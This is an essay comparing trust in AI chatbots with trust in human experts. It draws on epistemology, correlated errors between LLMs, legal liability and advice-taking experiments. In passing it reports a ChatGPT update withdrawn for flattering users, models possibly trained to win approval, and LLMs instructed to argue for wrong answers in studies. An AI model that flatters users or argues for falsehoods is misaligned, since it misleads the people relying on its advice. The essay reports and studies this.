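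Viehoff raises a problem for those who would stop speaking of trust in machines. If trust does not apply to machines, neither does distrust, and people lose a natural way to criticise them. A newspaper could advise its readers not to rely on a medical chatbot, but it could say the same of a toaster, which nobody expects to give medical advice. Telling readers to distrust the chatbot implies that it ought to give sound medical advice and probably won't.

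## The view that the difference lies in scale and accountability

Defenders of this view think the limits on human advisers matter more than any difference in how people respond to human and AI advisers. People can trust a bad doctor as readily as a bad chatbot, but a medical board can stop the doctor practising, patients can sue, and even a busy doctor advises only a few thousand people. Societies have spent centuries building checks on human advisers and have barely begun to build them for AI.

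This view would be wrong if the checks on human advisers did little good, or if AI advisers already faced checks that worked as well. Label experiments can't refute it, because it doesn't predict that the label will matter.

### Why laypeople have to defer

People lack the time and ability to verify every expert claim. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that laypeople have not done the research behind the claim and usually lack the training to do it. They can't judge how good the expert's evidence is, and may not even understand it. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus, so he doubted that he could ever assess the evidence for relativity. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because people who always insist on their own judgement end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

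Laypeople can usually check an expert only by asking other experts. For example, a patient might ask a family doctor to recommend a cardiologist. Hardwig pointed out that a chain of people relying on one another is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Schwartz relied on Cohen, who relied on Google Bard, which produced citations to court cases that did not exist.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski went further in 2012, arguing that an authority's judgement should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. According to *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she adapted this idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If you accept the law's authority, you stop at a red light because the law requires it. You still have other reasons, such as your hurry and the likely fine, but you leave them out of the decision.

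The main argument for this concerns accuracy. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) describes an experiment that Zagzebski used to support it. A light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green, so they are right 75% of the time. People bet on green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Similarly, someone who sometimes overrules a better adviser will usually do worse than someone who never does.

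Lackey replies that you could get the same result without setting your own reasons aside, by giving the expert's word so much weight that it always outweighs them. You could do better still by following the expert except when you know the expert is wrong. Zagzebski accepts that you should ignore a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, but Lackey asks how you could recognise this as absurd if you had set aside everything you knew about pills. *Preemptive Authority* (2021) defends Zagzebski's side and accepts the awkward consequence that outrageousness alone is no reason to reject an expert's judgement.

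Lackey would treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony alongside other evidence. This seems safer with chatbots, which can give an excellent answer to one question and an absurd answer to the next. Lackey also warns that people who have relied on one authority for years may have gathered little evidence of their own, leaving them with nothing else to rely on if that authority fails them.

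### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Laypeople who can't judge the evidence have to judge the expert instead. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, identifies five things that might help a novice choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, observes that people now face the same problem when two AIs disagree, and suggests reasoning about an AI as if it were a human witness, without assuming that it has beliefs.

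Novices can rarely check an expert's premises, but they can notice when one of two debating experts answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman considered this a reasonable sign of greater expertise. He was more wary of quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater or a coached witness can give them without knowing more. An LLM will usually argue either side equally smoothly when asked, so its debating skill is poor evidence of expertise, although users who can follow an argument can still judge it for themselves.

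Credentials are also weaker evidence of reliability for an AI than for a person. A bar exam does not need to test whether people know not to invent cases, because anyone who passes almost certainly does, but an LLM may pass the same exam and still invent them. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) argues that Goldman's criteria for expertise are outdated for LLMs and that LLMs can be credible experts only in limited circumstances.

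To show why interests matter, Goldman cited a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot's user can easily find out which company makes it, but not how that company's interests affected a particular answer. Goldman worried more about biases that a whole field shares, because other experts in the field will not expose them. If all AI companies train their models to win users' approval, a user who compares several chatbots may find that they all flatter.

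Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. A novice who can't check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. In one respect, a track record is easier to establish for AI than for people, because researchers can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers before anyone relies on it, which no patient could do with a doctor.

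But a track record is useful only if the adviser stays the same, and companies often change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. In 2023 the computer scientist James Zou and his colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, on identifying prime numbers. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Doctors change too, but rarely that quickly. Someone who has used ChatGPT happily for two years has dealt with several advisers, and the latest may have hardly any track record. Software developers can often keep using a fixed version of a model, but people who use the ordinary app usually can't.

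### Asking a second AI

The remaining source of evidence is agreement, which Goldman thought people could easily overrate. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence, however many there are. A second opinion counts only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Suppose you ask two advisers a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If not, the answer depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the advisers always err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that, for two advisers with the same error rate q, reduces to:

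probability that both are wrong = q² + ρq(1 − q)

With a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 6.4%. When the first adviser is wrong, the second will now agree 64% of the time, instead of 10%. Agreement is then much weaker evidence that the answer is right:

| Correlation between errors | Both advisers wrong | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.2% |
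| 0.25 | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Recent measurements for LLMs mostly fall in the middle of this table. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of freely downloadable models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models that judged how one sentence relates to another. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found averages of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 models on two sets of questions. At a correlation of 0.4, agreement from a second AI roughly halves the chance of error, while agreement between independent advisers would cut it by almost nine-tenths.

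Choosing a chatbot from another company helps only a little. In Chen's tests, the average correlation between models from different companies was 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.38 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.40 for models from the same company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models matched more often, so using better models does not solve the problem either.

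The results for particular pairs vary widely. Kohli's highest correlation, 0.60, was between a Claude model and a Gemini model, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. That comparison used different tasks and a different measure of error, so two models that err independently on one kind of question may err together on another.

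Human experts also share errors, because they attend the same schools and read the same journals. Kohli estimates that the nine models were worth about two independent votes, and that a similar panel of people would have been worth four to six. The estimate for people is probably too high, because Kohli defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct.

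### One adviser for a million people

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that more than a billion people a month used Google's Gemini app. Many of these users never ask for advice. But if one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users acted on the same bad answer, that would be 1.2 million people.

An adviser with a million clients does no more harm, on average, than a million equally reliable advisers with one client each. Suppose a million people ask the same question, and any adviser has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If they consult a million independent advisers, about 100,000 people will be misled, and the number will almost always be within 1,000 of that. If they all consult one adviser that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 10% chance that it misleads all of them and a 90% chance that it misleads nobody, so the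 expected number is still 100,000.

Scale changes how harm is spread but not its expected size, as long as each person's loss is separate. How it is spread matters when losses make one another worse. For example, hospitals could treat 100,000 poisonings over several years, but not in one weekend. It also matters when people would otherwise have corrected each other, since a friend who consulted the same chatbot is unlikely to spot its mistake.

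Shared advisers can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, the average applicant gets five interviews however the employers rank people. If every employer ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each used a randomly chosen LLM, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so careful human recruiters might have rejected many of them too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this concern to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent judgements would.

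Errors that LLMs share do not necessarily spread to the people who consult them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, examined 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. People's forecasts moved towards what LLMs would have predicted, but Spiro found no clear influence from LLMs after allowing for forecasters learning the truth by other means. The study was too small to detect a modest effect. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than the models Spiro tested, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

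### Who answers for bad advice

Doctors and lawyers need a licence, and the body that issues it can take it away. If their work falls below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner and harms a client, the client can sue for malpractice. Some advisers also have a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests before their own. In 1963 the US Supreme Court recognised that investment advisers have this duty under federal law. Professionals usually also have to keep what their clients tell them confidential.

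General-purpose chatbots hold no professional licence, and as of late 2026 neither US federal law nor EU law makes their providers fiduciaries for their users. At state level, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI in August 2025, and since January 2026 California has barred AI products from implying that they provide care from a licensed health professional. These laws stop a chatbot from posing as a professional, but they do not hold it to a professional's standard of care when it gives advice under its own name.

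Courts have ruled differently on who pays when a chatbot is wrong. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the case concerned a company's statement about its own fares on its own website.

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that he had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025, the judge ruled that this was not defamation, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. A surgeon could not normally defeat a malpractice claim by having warned patients that surgeons make mistakes.

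Product liability may be more useful to people harmed by an AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

A new European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, including psychological harm, but not purely financial loss, so it will not help someone who loses their savings by following a chatbot's advice. Information is not a product under the directive, so courts may have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a fault in the software or incorrect information. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,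 but these fines do not compensate the person who took the advice.

The older rules still work when a professional uses a chatbot on a client's behalf, because the professional is responsible for the work no matter who or what produced it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Legal duties are also weaker in practice than on paper. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Madoff owed his clients a fiduciary duty throughout his fraud. These duties may still deter carelessness in advisers who are never sued, but the gap between human and AI advisers is narrower than their legal obligations suggest.

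### Newspapers, textbooks and drug labels

Critics of this view can reply that people gave advice on a huge scale before AI, and often escaped liability for it. Two Americans who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not liable. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product.

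A company can be liable for advice it gives to many people, as drug makers can be for their labels. In 2009 the US Supreme Court upheld an award to Diana Levine, a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The manufacturer was responsible for the label's inadequate warning even though the government had approved the label. So the number of people chatbots advise does not explain why their makers should be less accountable than doctors.

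Chatbots also differ from publications in that they respond to each user's circumstances, a distinction that has mattered in US law. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Christopher Lowe to keep publishing investment newsletters after he had lost his registration as an adviser, because the newsletters did not respond to any individual client's circumstances. A chatbot combines the reach of a newsletter with the personal advice that normally brings stricter duties. Its answers are also private. A newspaper's many readers will probably include a doctor who notices a dangerous tip and complains, but often only the user sees a chatbot's answer.

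The critics' better point is that a company can correct a single AI adviser everywhere at once. Doctors went on bleeding patients for decades after Pierre Louis published figures against the practice in the 1830s, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But a company can make a model worse just as quickly, and it can't correct a mistake until someone notices it.

A correction also comes too late for people who have already acted on the advice, and they may never hear of it. An AI company could do better than a newspaper, which does not know who read the tip about horseradish. The company often has a record of who received which answer, and it could write to those users, as car makers write to owners of cars with faulty brakes.

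## Do people notice when an adviser is unreliable?

The surest way to find out that an adviser is unreliable is to compare the advice with the right answers. But people often learn those answers late or never, so it also matters whether they can recognise a bad adviser without them.

If overtrust in AI is the old mistake with a new adviser, people should notice unreliability equally well in a person and a machine whose errors are equally visible. If people defer to machines, they should be slower to notice a machine's errors, because they check less. If they mostly trust machines too little, they should notice a machine's errors easily and judge it more harshly for them than they would a person. The contrast should be sharpest if AI defeats people's usual cues. In that case, people who don't know the correct answers should be able to tell good human advisers from bad ones but not good chatbots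 from bad ones, and learning the answers should close most of the gap. The remaining two views imply little about noticing unreliability, since one concerns the meaning of trust and the other concerns what happens after someone has followed bad advice.

### Judging advisers without the answers

People can sometimes judge an adviser without knowing who was right. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's research, participants estimating the dates of historical events responded to the quality of the advice they received, although nobody told them the correct dates. Yaniv notes that they still gave both good and poor advice less weight than their own opinions.

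The advice in that research included a range as well as a best estimate, which gave participants several clues to the adviser's reliability. If the question is when the US Constitution was signed, an adviser who gives a range of 1100 to 2020 is plainly unsure, and one who guesses 1450 plainly knows little American history. An adviser who says 1778 may remind you of something you half knew, and you can then check the advice against it.

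People can also judge an adviser's reliability by whether the adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, briefly showed 46 people two boxes of dots and asked which contained more. Participants answered, said how sure they were, heard an adviser's opinion and answered again. The four advisers were photographs of women with recorded voices, and a computer decided what each one said. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser said she was sure only when she was right, while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether she was right. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

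Participants followed the more accurate advisers more, and also those whose confidence was informative, with or without the tone. Pescetelli and Yeung think that people without feedback manage this by noticing how often an adviser agrees with them. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a two-choice question:

probability of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

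Participants were right about 70% of the time before they heard any advice. An adviser who is right 80% of the time would agree with them on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. This difference is small, but people can tell the advisers apart more easily if they pay most attention to the questions they feel sure about. On questions that people get right 95% of the time, the better adviser agrees with them 77% of the time and the worse one 59%. On questions where they are guessing, both advisers agree with them half the time, so people who know nothing about a subject can't use agreement to judge an adviser.

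Agreement also misleads people when an adviser shares their errors. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. One inaccurate adviser agreed with participants on about 79% of the questions they had got right and 83% of those they had got wrong, so her agreement was a slight sign that they were mistaken. Participants without feedback reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often, and their ratings did not reflect the advisers' accuracy. Accurate advisers did influence participants' answers more than inaccurate ones, but agreement had the larger effect.

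The same bias affects whom people consult. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung let participants get to know two computer-generated advisers and then choose between them. Without feedback, people could tell an accurate adviser from an inaccurate one, but they also leaned towards advisers who agreed with them. When the choice was between an accurate adviser and one who tended to agree with them, people with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the choices of people without feedback varied widely.

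A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could therefore earn their trust without being accurate, and so could a flattering colleague. These experiments can't show whether people would notice the unreliability sooner in the chatbot or in the colleague. The advisers in the experiments looked or sounded like people but gave only short answers, and participants could not ask them to explain.

### An LLM that is always wrong

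Jones and colleagues gave people much more to go on, because their advisers argued in conversation. All four of their experiments followed roughly the same steps:

1. Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were of each answer.
2. They discussed four of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each. They had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about the other two. The adviser supported their answer on two of the four and opposed it on the other two.
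3. After each conversation they answered the question again. Some participants then saw the correct answer.
4. They discussed a fifth question, on which the adviser always opposed their answer, and the researchers recorded whether they switched.

The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an LLM made by OpenAI. The researchers told it which answer to defend, which let them control its record on the first four questions. They warned participants that the adviser might be wrong, but did not tell them it was following instructions.

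| Experiment | Did participants see the correct answers? | Switched when the LLM had always been right | Switched when it had been right half the time | Switched when it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations only) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (conversations only) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

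Without feedback, the LLM's record made no clear difference to how persuasive it was. In Experiment 2, an LLM that had defended four wrong answers in a row was as persuasive as one that had defended four right ones. Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with 420 people, randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. This time the fifth question was the one participants were most confidently right about, and the LLM always argued for the wrong answer to it. Without feedback, the LLM that had been wrong on the first four questions persuaded more people than the one that had been right, though the difference could have been due to chance.

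People became warier with feedback, but not always wary enough. In Experiment 1, participants were very unsure about the fifth question, and 61% of them switched to the answer of an LLM they had just seen fail four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

People could learn from the LLM's record without conversing with it. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Among those who received feedback, 25% followed the hint on the last question if earlier hints had been right, compared with 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

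Participants without feedback resisted many of the false claims. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the LLM persuaded 81% of participants who disagreed with it when it defended the right answer and 48% when it defended the wrong one. In Experiment 2, participants also rated the LLM that had always been right as making fewer errors than the others. They seem to have doubted particular claims without becoming warier of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the LLM was unreliable.

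This result is compatible with Pescetelli and Yeung's, because Jones and colleagues had made agreement uninformative. The LLM agreed with each participant on two of the first four questions regardless of its record, and participants had been confidently wrong about half of those questions. They had to judge the LLM by its arguments, which did not reveal when it was unreliable.

The questions in the experiments were difficult, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People's confidence is usually a better guide to whether they are right, so they may notice unreliable advisers more often outside the laboratory. But on subjects where intuition misleads most people, comparing a chatbot's answers with their own may tell them little about how reliable it is.

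Participants who saw the LLM fail were also unsure why. After Experiment 1, those whose LLM had always been wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. The LLM could have answered correctly but had been instructed to mislead them. People can notice that an adviser is unreliable and still misunderstand the danger, since someone who suspects only ignorance might think it safe to ask about another subject.

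### When the truth has an advantage

When researchers told LLMs to argue for false answers to 30 questions, the LLMs abandoned the false position in only 8% of conversations. Still, a falsehood may be hard to defend when someone asks questions about it. One of the 30 questions described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked on which day it would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. LLMs told to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations, which was an exceptionally high rate.

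To measure the advantage of truth, Jones and colleagues combined the conversations from all four experiments where the LLM's record could not affect the comparison. LLMs persuaded people who disagreed with them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The gap was larger for people who were more confident in their original answers. It was about one percentage point for people who were 50% sure and 17 points for people who were 90% sure.

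Conversation therefore seems to help people spot falsehoods mainly when they already know something about the subject. True one-line hints were no more persuasive than false ones, even when people were confident, so asking questions probably does help. But people often consult a chatbot because they are unsure, and its false answers are then about as persuasive as its true ones.

Participants who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but they may not have been better at noticing errors, since someone who resists every argument will also reject good ones.

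### Human and LLM advisers compared

Only Experiment 4 included human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 people online and paired some of them so that one advised the other. The rest took advice from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answer after each question. The adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions, and argued for the correct answer on the fifth about half the time.

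| | LLM adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participant ended with the adviser's answer, all conversations | 83% | 65% |
| First conversation, when they disagreed | 83% | 50% |
| Fifth question, after the adviser had always been right | 90% | 51% |
| Fifth question, after the adviser had been right half the time | 55% | 45% |
| Fifth question, adviser arguing for the truth | 78% | 65% |
| Fifth question, adviser arguing for a falsehood | 63% | 33% |

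The figures in the first row include conversations in which the adviser supported the participant's own answer, so they don't measure persuasion alone. When the adviser and participant initially disagreed, the LLM's lead was 33 points rather than 18. Participants had not yet seen a track record, so past accuracy cannot explain this lead.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in LLMs starts high, and that seeing errors lowers it more than seeing successes raises it. In the planned comparison, a perfect record raised the LLM's success only from 83% to 90%, which could have been chance. However, the LLM had mostly argued for the truth in those first conversations, and did so only half the time on the fifth question. A fairer but unplanned comparison showed a rise from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore add some trust, but people already trusted the LLM before it had one.

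A good record clearly helped the LLM more than it helped human advisers. At least once they had seen the correct answers, participants followed an LLM that had been right half the time much less than one that had always been right. The deference view would predict a slower reaction to the LLM's errors. People may hold errors against a machine more than against a person, as research on reactions to a single machine error suggests. But participants still followed the fallible LLM at least as often as the fallible people, so this was hardly undertrust.

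Oddly, participants did not rate the human advisers as more reliable even though they knew these advisers had seldom been wrong. One possible reason is that people expect a machine to behave consistently, and so treat its record as a better guide to future performance than a person's. Another is that the human advisers often explained the right answer badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the truth, compared with about 5% for the LLM. One told a participant that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Someone who hears this and then learns that the adviser chose the right answer may reasonably think the adviser was just lucky, which is true in a sense because the researchers had assigned the answer.

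Human advisers did much better with true claims than with false ones, while the LLM's advantage for true claims was only marginally significant. The difference between these two advantages was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that people are better at seeing through falsehoods from other people than from an LLM.

Human advisers were least persuasive when they had to argue for a false answer after giving the right one themselves, succeeding only 26% of the time. People may find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false, and listeners can pick up on this. LLMs may find this less difficult.

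The human advisers were also a weak comparison, because they were ordinary people defending assigned positions on subjects they often knew little about. The LLM's messages were about four times as long as theirs, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. Human experts, such as physics teachers, might have closed much of the gap.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Of those with the LLM, 94% correctly judged it to be an AI, so beliefs about machines could still have influenced them. Of those with a human adviser, 53% thought they had talked to an AI, and they followed the adviser on the fifth question about as often as those who did not (51% and 47%). This comparison is small, and participants were not randomly assigned their beliefs, but it suggests that the arguments mattered more than the supposed source.

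The experiment also lacks the comparison most relevant to the view that people's usual cues for judging advisers fail with AI. Everyone saw the correct answers, and nobody talked to a human adviser without that feedback, so we don't know whether people would have recognised a consistently wrong person any better than they recognised a consistently wrong LLM.

### Scrutiny in ordinary conversations

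Chatbot users outside the laboratory do question some answers, but how often they do so varies widely between conversations. Biswas and Lin found that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. Users can often check technical help for themselves, for example by seeing whether a program runs.

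The wording of an answer had little to do with whether users questioned it. They were only slightly more likely to question an answer when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. They also had little to check, since about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority but only 1.3% included a web address, at least in the surviving records.

One dispute did not seem to make users much warier of the next answer. Users disputed an answer about 25 percentage points more often after disputing the previous one than after accepting it. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, the gap was still about 18 points, so most of it arose because some conversations contained more disputes throughout. Jones's participants similarly resisted false claims without turning against the LLM that made them, but the comparison is loose because nobody checked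 whether the disputed answers were wrong.

### Prompt feedback

Prompt feedback has the best evidence of the possible remedies. It made people more cautious with an unreliable LLM in Experiments 1 and 3, and led Jaquiery and Yeung's participants to choose accuracy over agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung cite research by Sah and colleagues (2013), which found that confident advisers had more influence regardless of their accuracy when feedback was missing, but that confident errors backfired when feedback was easy to get.

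Feedback should therefore help with human advisers too, but Experiment 4 could not test this because everyone who took advice received feedback. Even with feedback, a human adviser's record of accuracy made little difference to how often people followed the advice. Those advisers may have made their correct answers less convincing by explaining them badly, which cannot happen with computer-generated advisers that give one-line answers.

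It is hard to notice that an adviser is unreliable when feedback comes late. A retirement plan may take 30 years to fail, and even then the cause may be bad luck. People can test an adviser sooner by asking questions they already know the answers to. This works with a person or a chatbot, but it only shows how reliable the adviser is on similar questions. For example, testing Google Bard on everyday subjects would not have shown Michael Cohen whether he could rely on it for court cases.

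### Answering first

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", or design that makes people think before they accept a machine's output. Biswas and Lin cite research on such designs by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), and say that they may reduce over-reliance but require more effort.

Answering first could help people notice errors by giving them something to compare with the advice, and the agreement method depends on it. But an adviser who argues well can still persuade people who have answered first. Every participant in Jones's experiments answered first, and about nine in ten still switched in Experiment 2. They might have been even easier to persuade without an answer of their own, but the experiments did not test this.

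In research on advice from people, participants normally answer before they see the advice, and they usually trust it too little, as Yaniv's students did. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) note that people with an opinion of their own give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Answering first therefore protects people from bad advice partly by making them use less advice of any kind. This helps when the adviser is often wrong and the person knows the subject, but it does harm when a much better adviser is available.

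### An AI that declines to answer

If an AI stays silent when it is likely to be wrong, people have fewer errors to notice. They may also take the advice it does give more seriously. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this possibility with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when it judged this useful, and for two decisions it displayed "No advice available."

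Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of those whose AI had sometimes declined to answer accepted the advice, compared with 38% of those whose AI had always answered. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Self-rated experts gradually stopped accepting advice from the AI that always gave it, even though its advice was always sound. Trust in the selective AI did not grow over time. Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of weighing one recommendation after another. Experts with the selective AI did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about two percentage points of the difference in acceptance.

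The AI in the experiment never gave bad advice, so the experiment measured whether people accept advice, not whether they notice when it is bad. The AI also declined to advise on randomly chosen occasions, so its silences did not indicate when it was reliable. People who relied on it more because they thought it was being selective were mistaken, although the mistake happened to do them no harm. A developer could exploit the same effect by making a poor adviser seem selective.

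No human adviser in this experiment declined to answer. The closest evidence is that Pescetelli and Yeung's participants gave more weight to advisers who were sure only when they were right. This suggests that people, whether or not they later learn the answers, value an adviser who admits doubt at the right times.

### An AI that corrects an expert

An AI can also expose someone else's errors. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows under Epistemic Dependence*, asked 157 people to plan a term's courses with an academic adviser in an online simulation. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that one course was not allowed. Either the adviser asked an AI to check the plan, an AI monitoring the conversation flagged the problem unprompted, or the adviser corrected the mistake without AI. Every participant got a valid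 plan in the end.

People noticed the mistake. They had less trust in an adviser who had made one and were less willing to use that adviser again, even though the mistake had done them no lasting harm. But they did not trust the AI any more for catching it. Trust fell least when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but the differences between the arrangements were not statistically significant.

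Seeing an AI correct a human expert helps people notice that the expert is unreliable, but it may not teach them much about the AI's reliability. One successful correction is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI would miss or how often it would object to a correct plan. An expert might also avoid a checking system that embarrasses them in front of clients, which would leave the clients worse off.

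Airlines train junior crew to correct their seniors, but Kim and colleagues did not have a second person correct either the human adviser or the AI, so it is unclear whether a human colleague would have earned more credit. A patient who saw a pharmacist overrule a chatbot's suggested dose would get the kind of prompt feedback that made Jones's participants more cautious, without needing to know any pharmacology.

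## Do people discount an adviser with something to gain?

An adviser who profits from a client's choice may give bad advice on purpose, or may sincerely come to favour whatever pays best. To allow for this, the client has to know about the adviser's interest, guess how much it has distorted the advice and correct by about the right amount.

The continuity view predicts that people who learn an adviser has something to gain will become equally wary of a machine and a person. The deference view predicts that they will be less wary of the machine. If people err because a chatbot seems to have nothing to gain, telling them what its maker stands to gain should remove much of the error.

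### Commissions and misconduct

Commissions distort human advice. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar, who sent people posing as customers to life-insurance agents in India. The agents mostly recommended policies that combine insurance with saving and pay high commissions. Whatever happened, a customer would have had the same cover and more savings by buying plain insurance and putting the rest of the money in a bank. When the agents had to disclose their commission on one type of policy, they recommended it less and switched to others with high commissions they didn't have to disclose.

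Clients also make little use of public records of advisers' misconduct. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of all registered US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterward, but other firms hired many of them. Anyone could have looked up these records online, but Egan and his co-authors suggest that some firms survive by serving clients who don't check them.

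### How disclosure can backfire

The usual remedy is to make advisers disclose their interests. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include it. But disclosure can also change what the adviser says, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Their experiment, with 147 students, worked like this:

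1. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value.
2. A client read the suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and estimated its value.
3. Clients earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their client was accurate, while others earned more when the client's estimate was too high.
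4. Some clients of the conflicted advisers saw a note in large type, just below the suggestion, explaining how the adviser earned money.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results:

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
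| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
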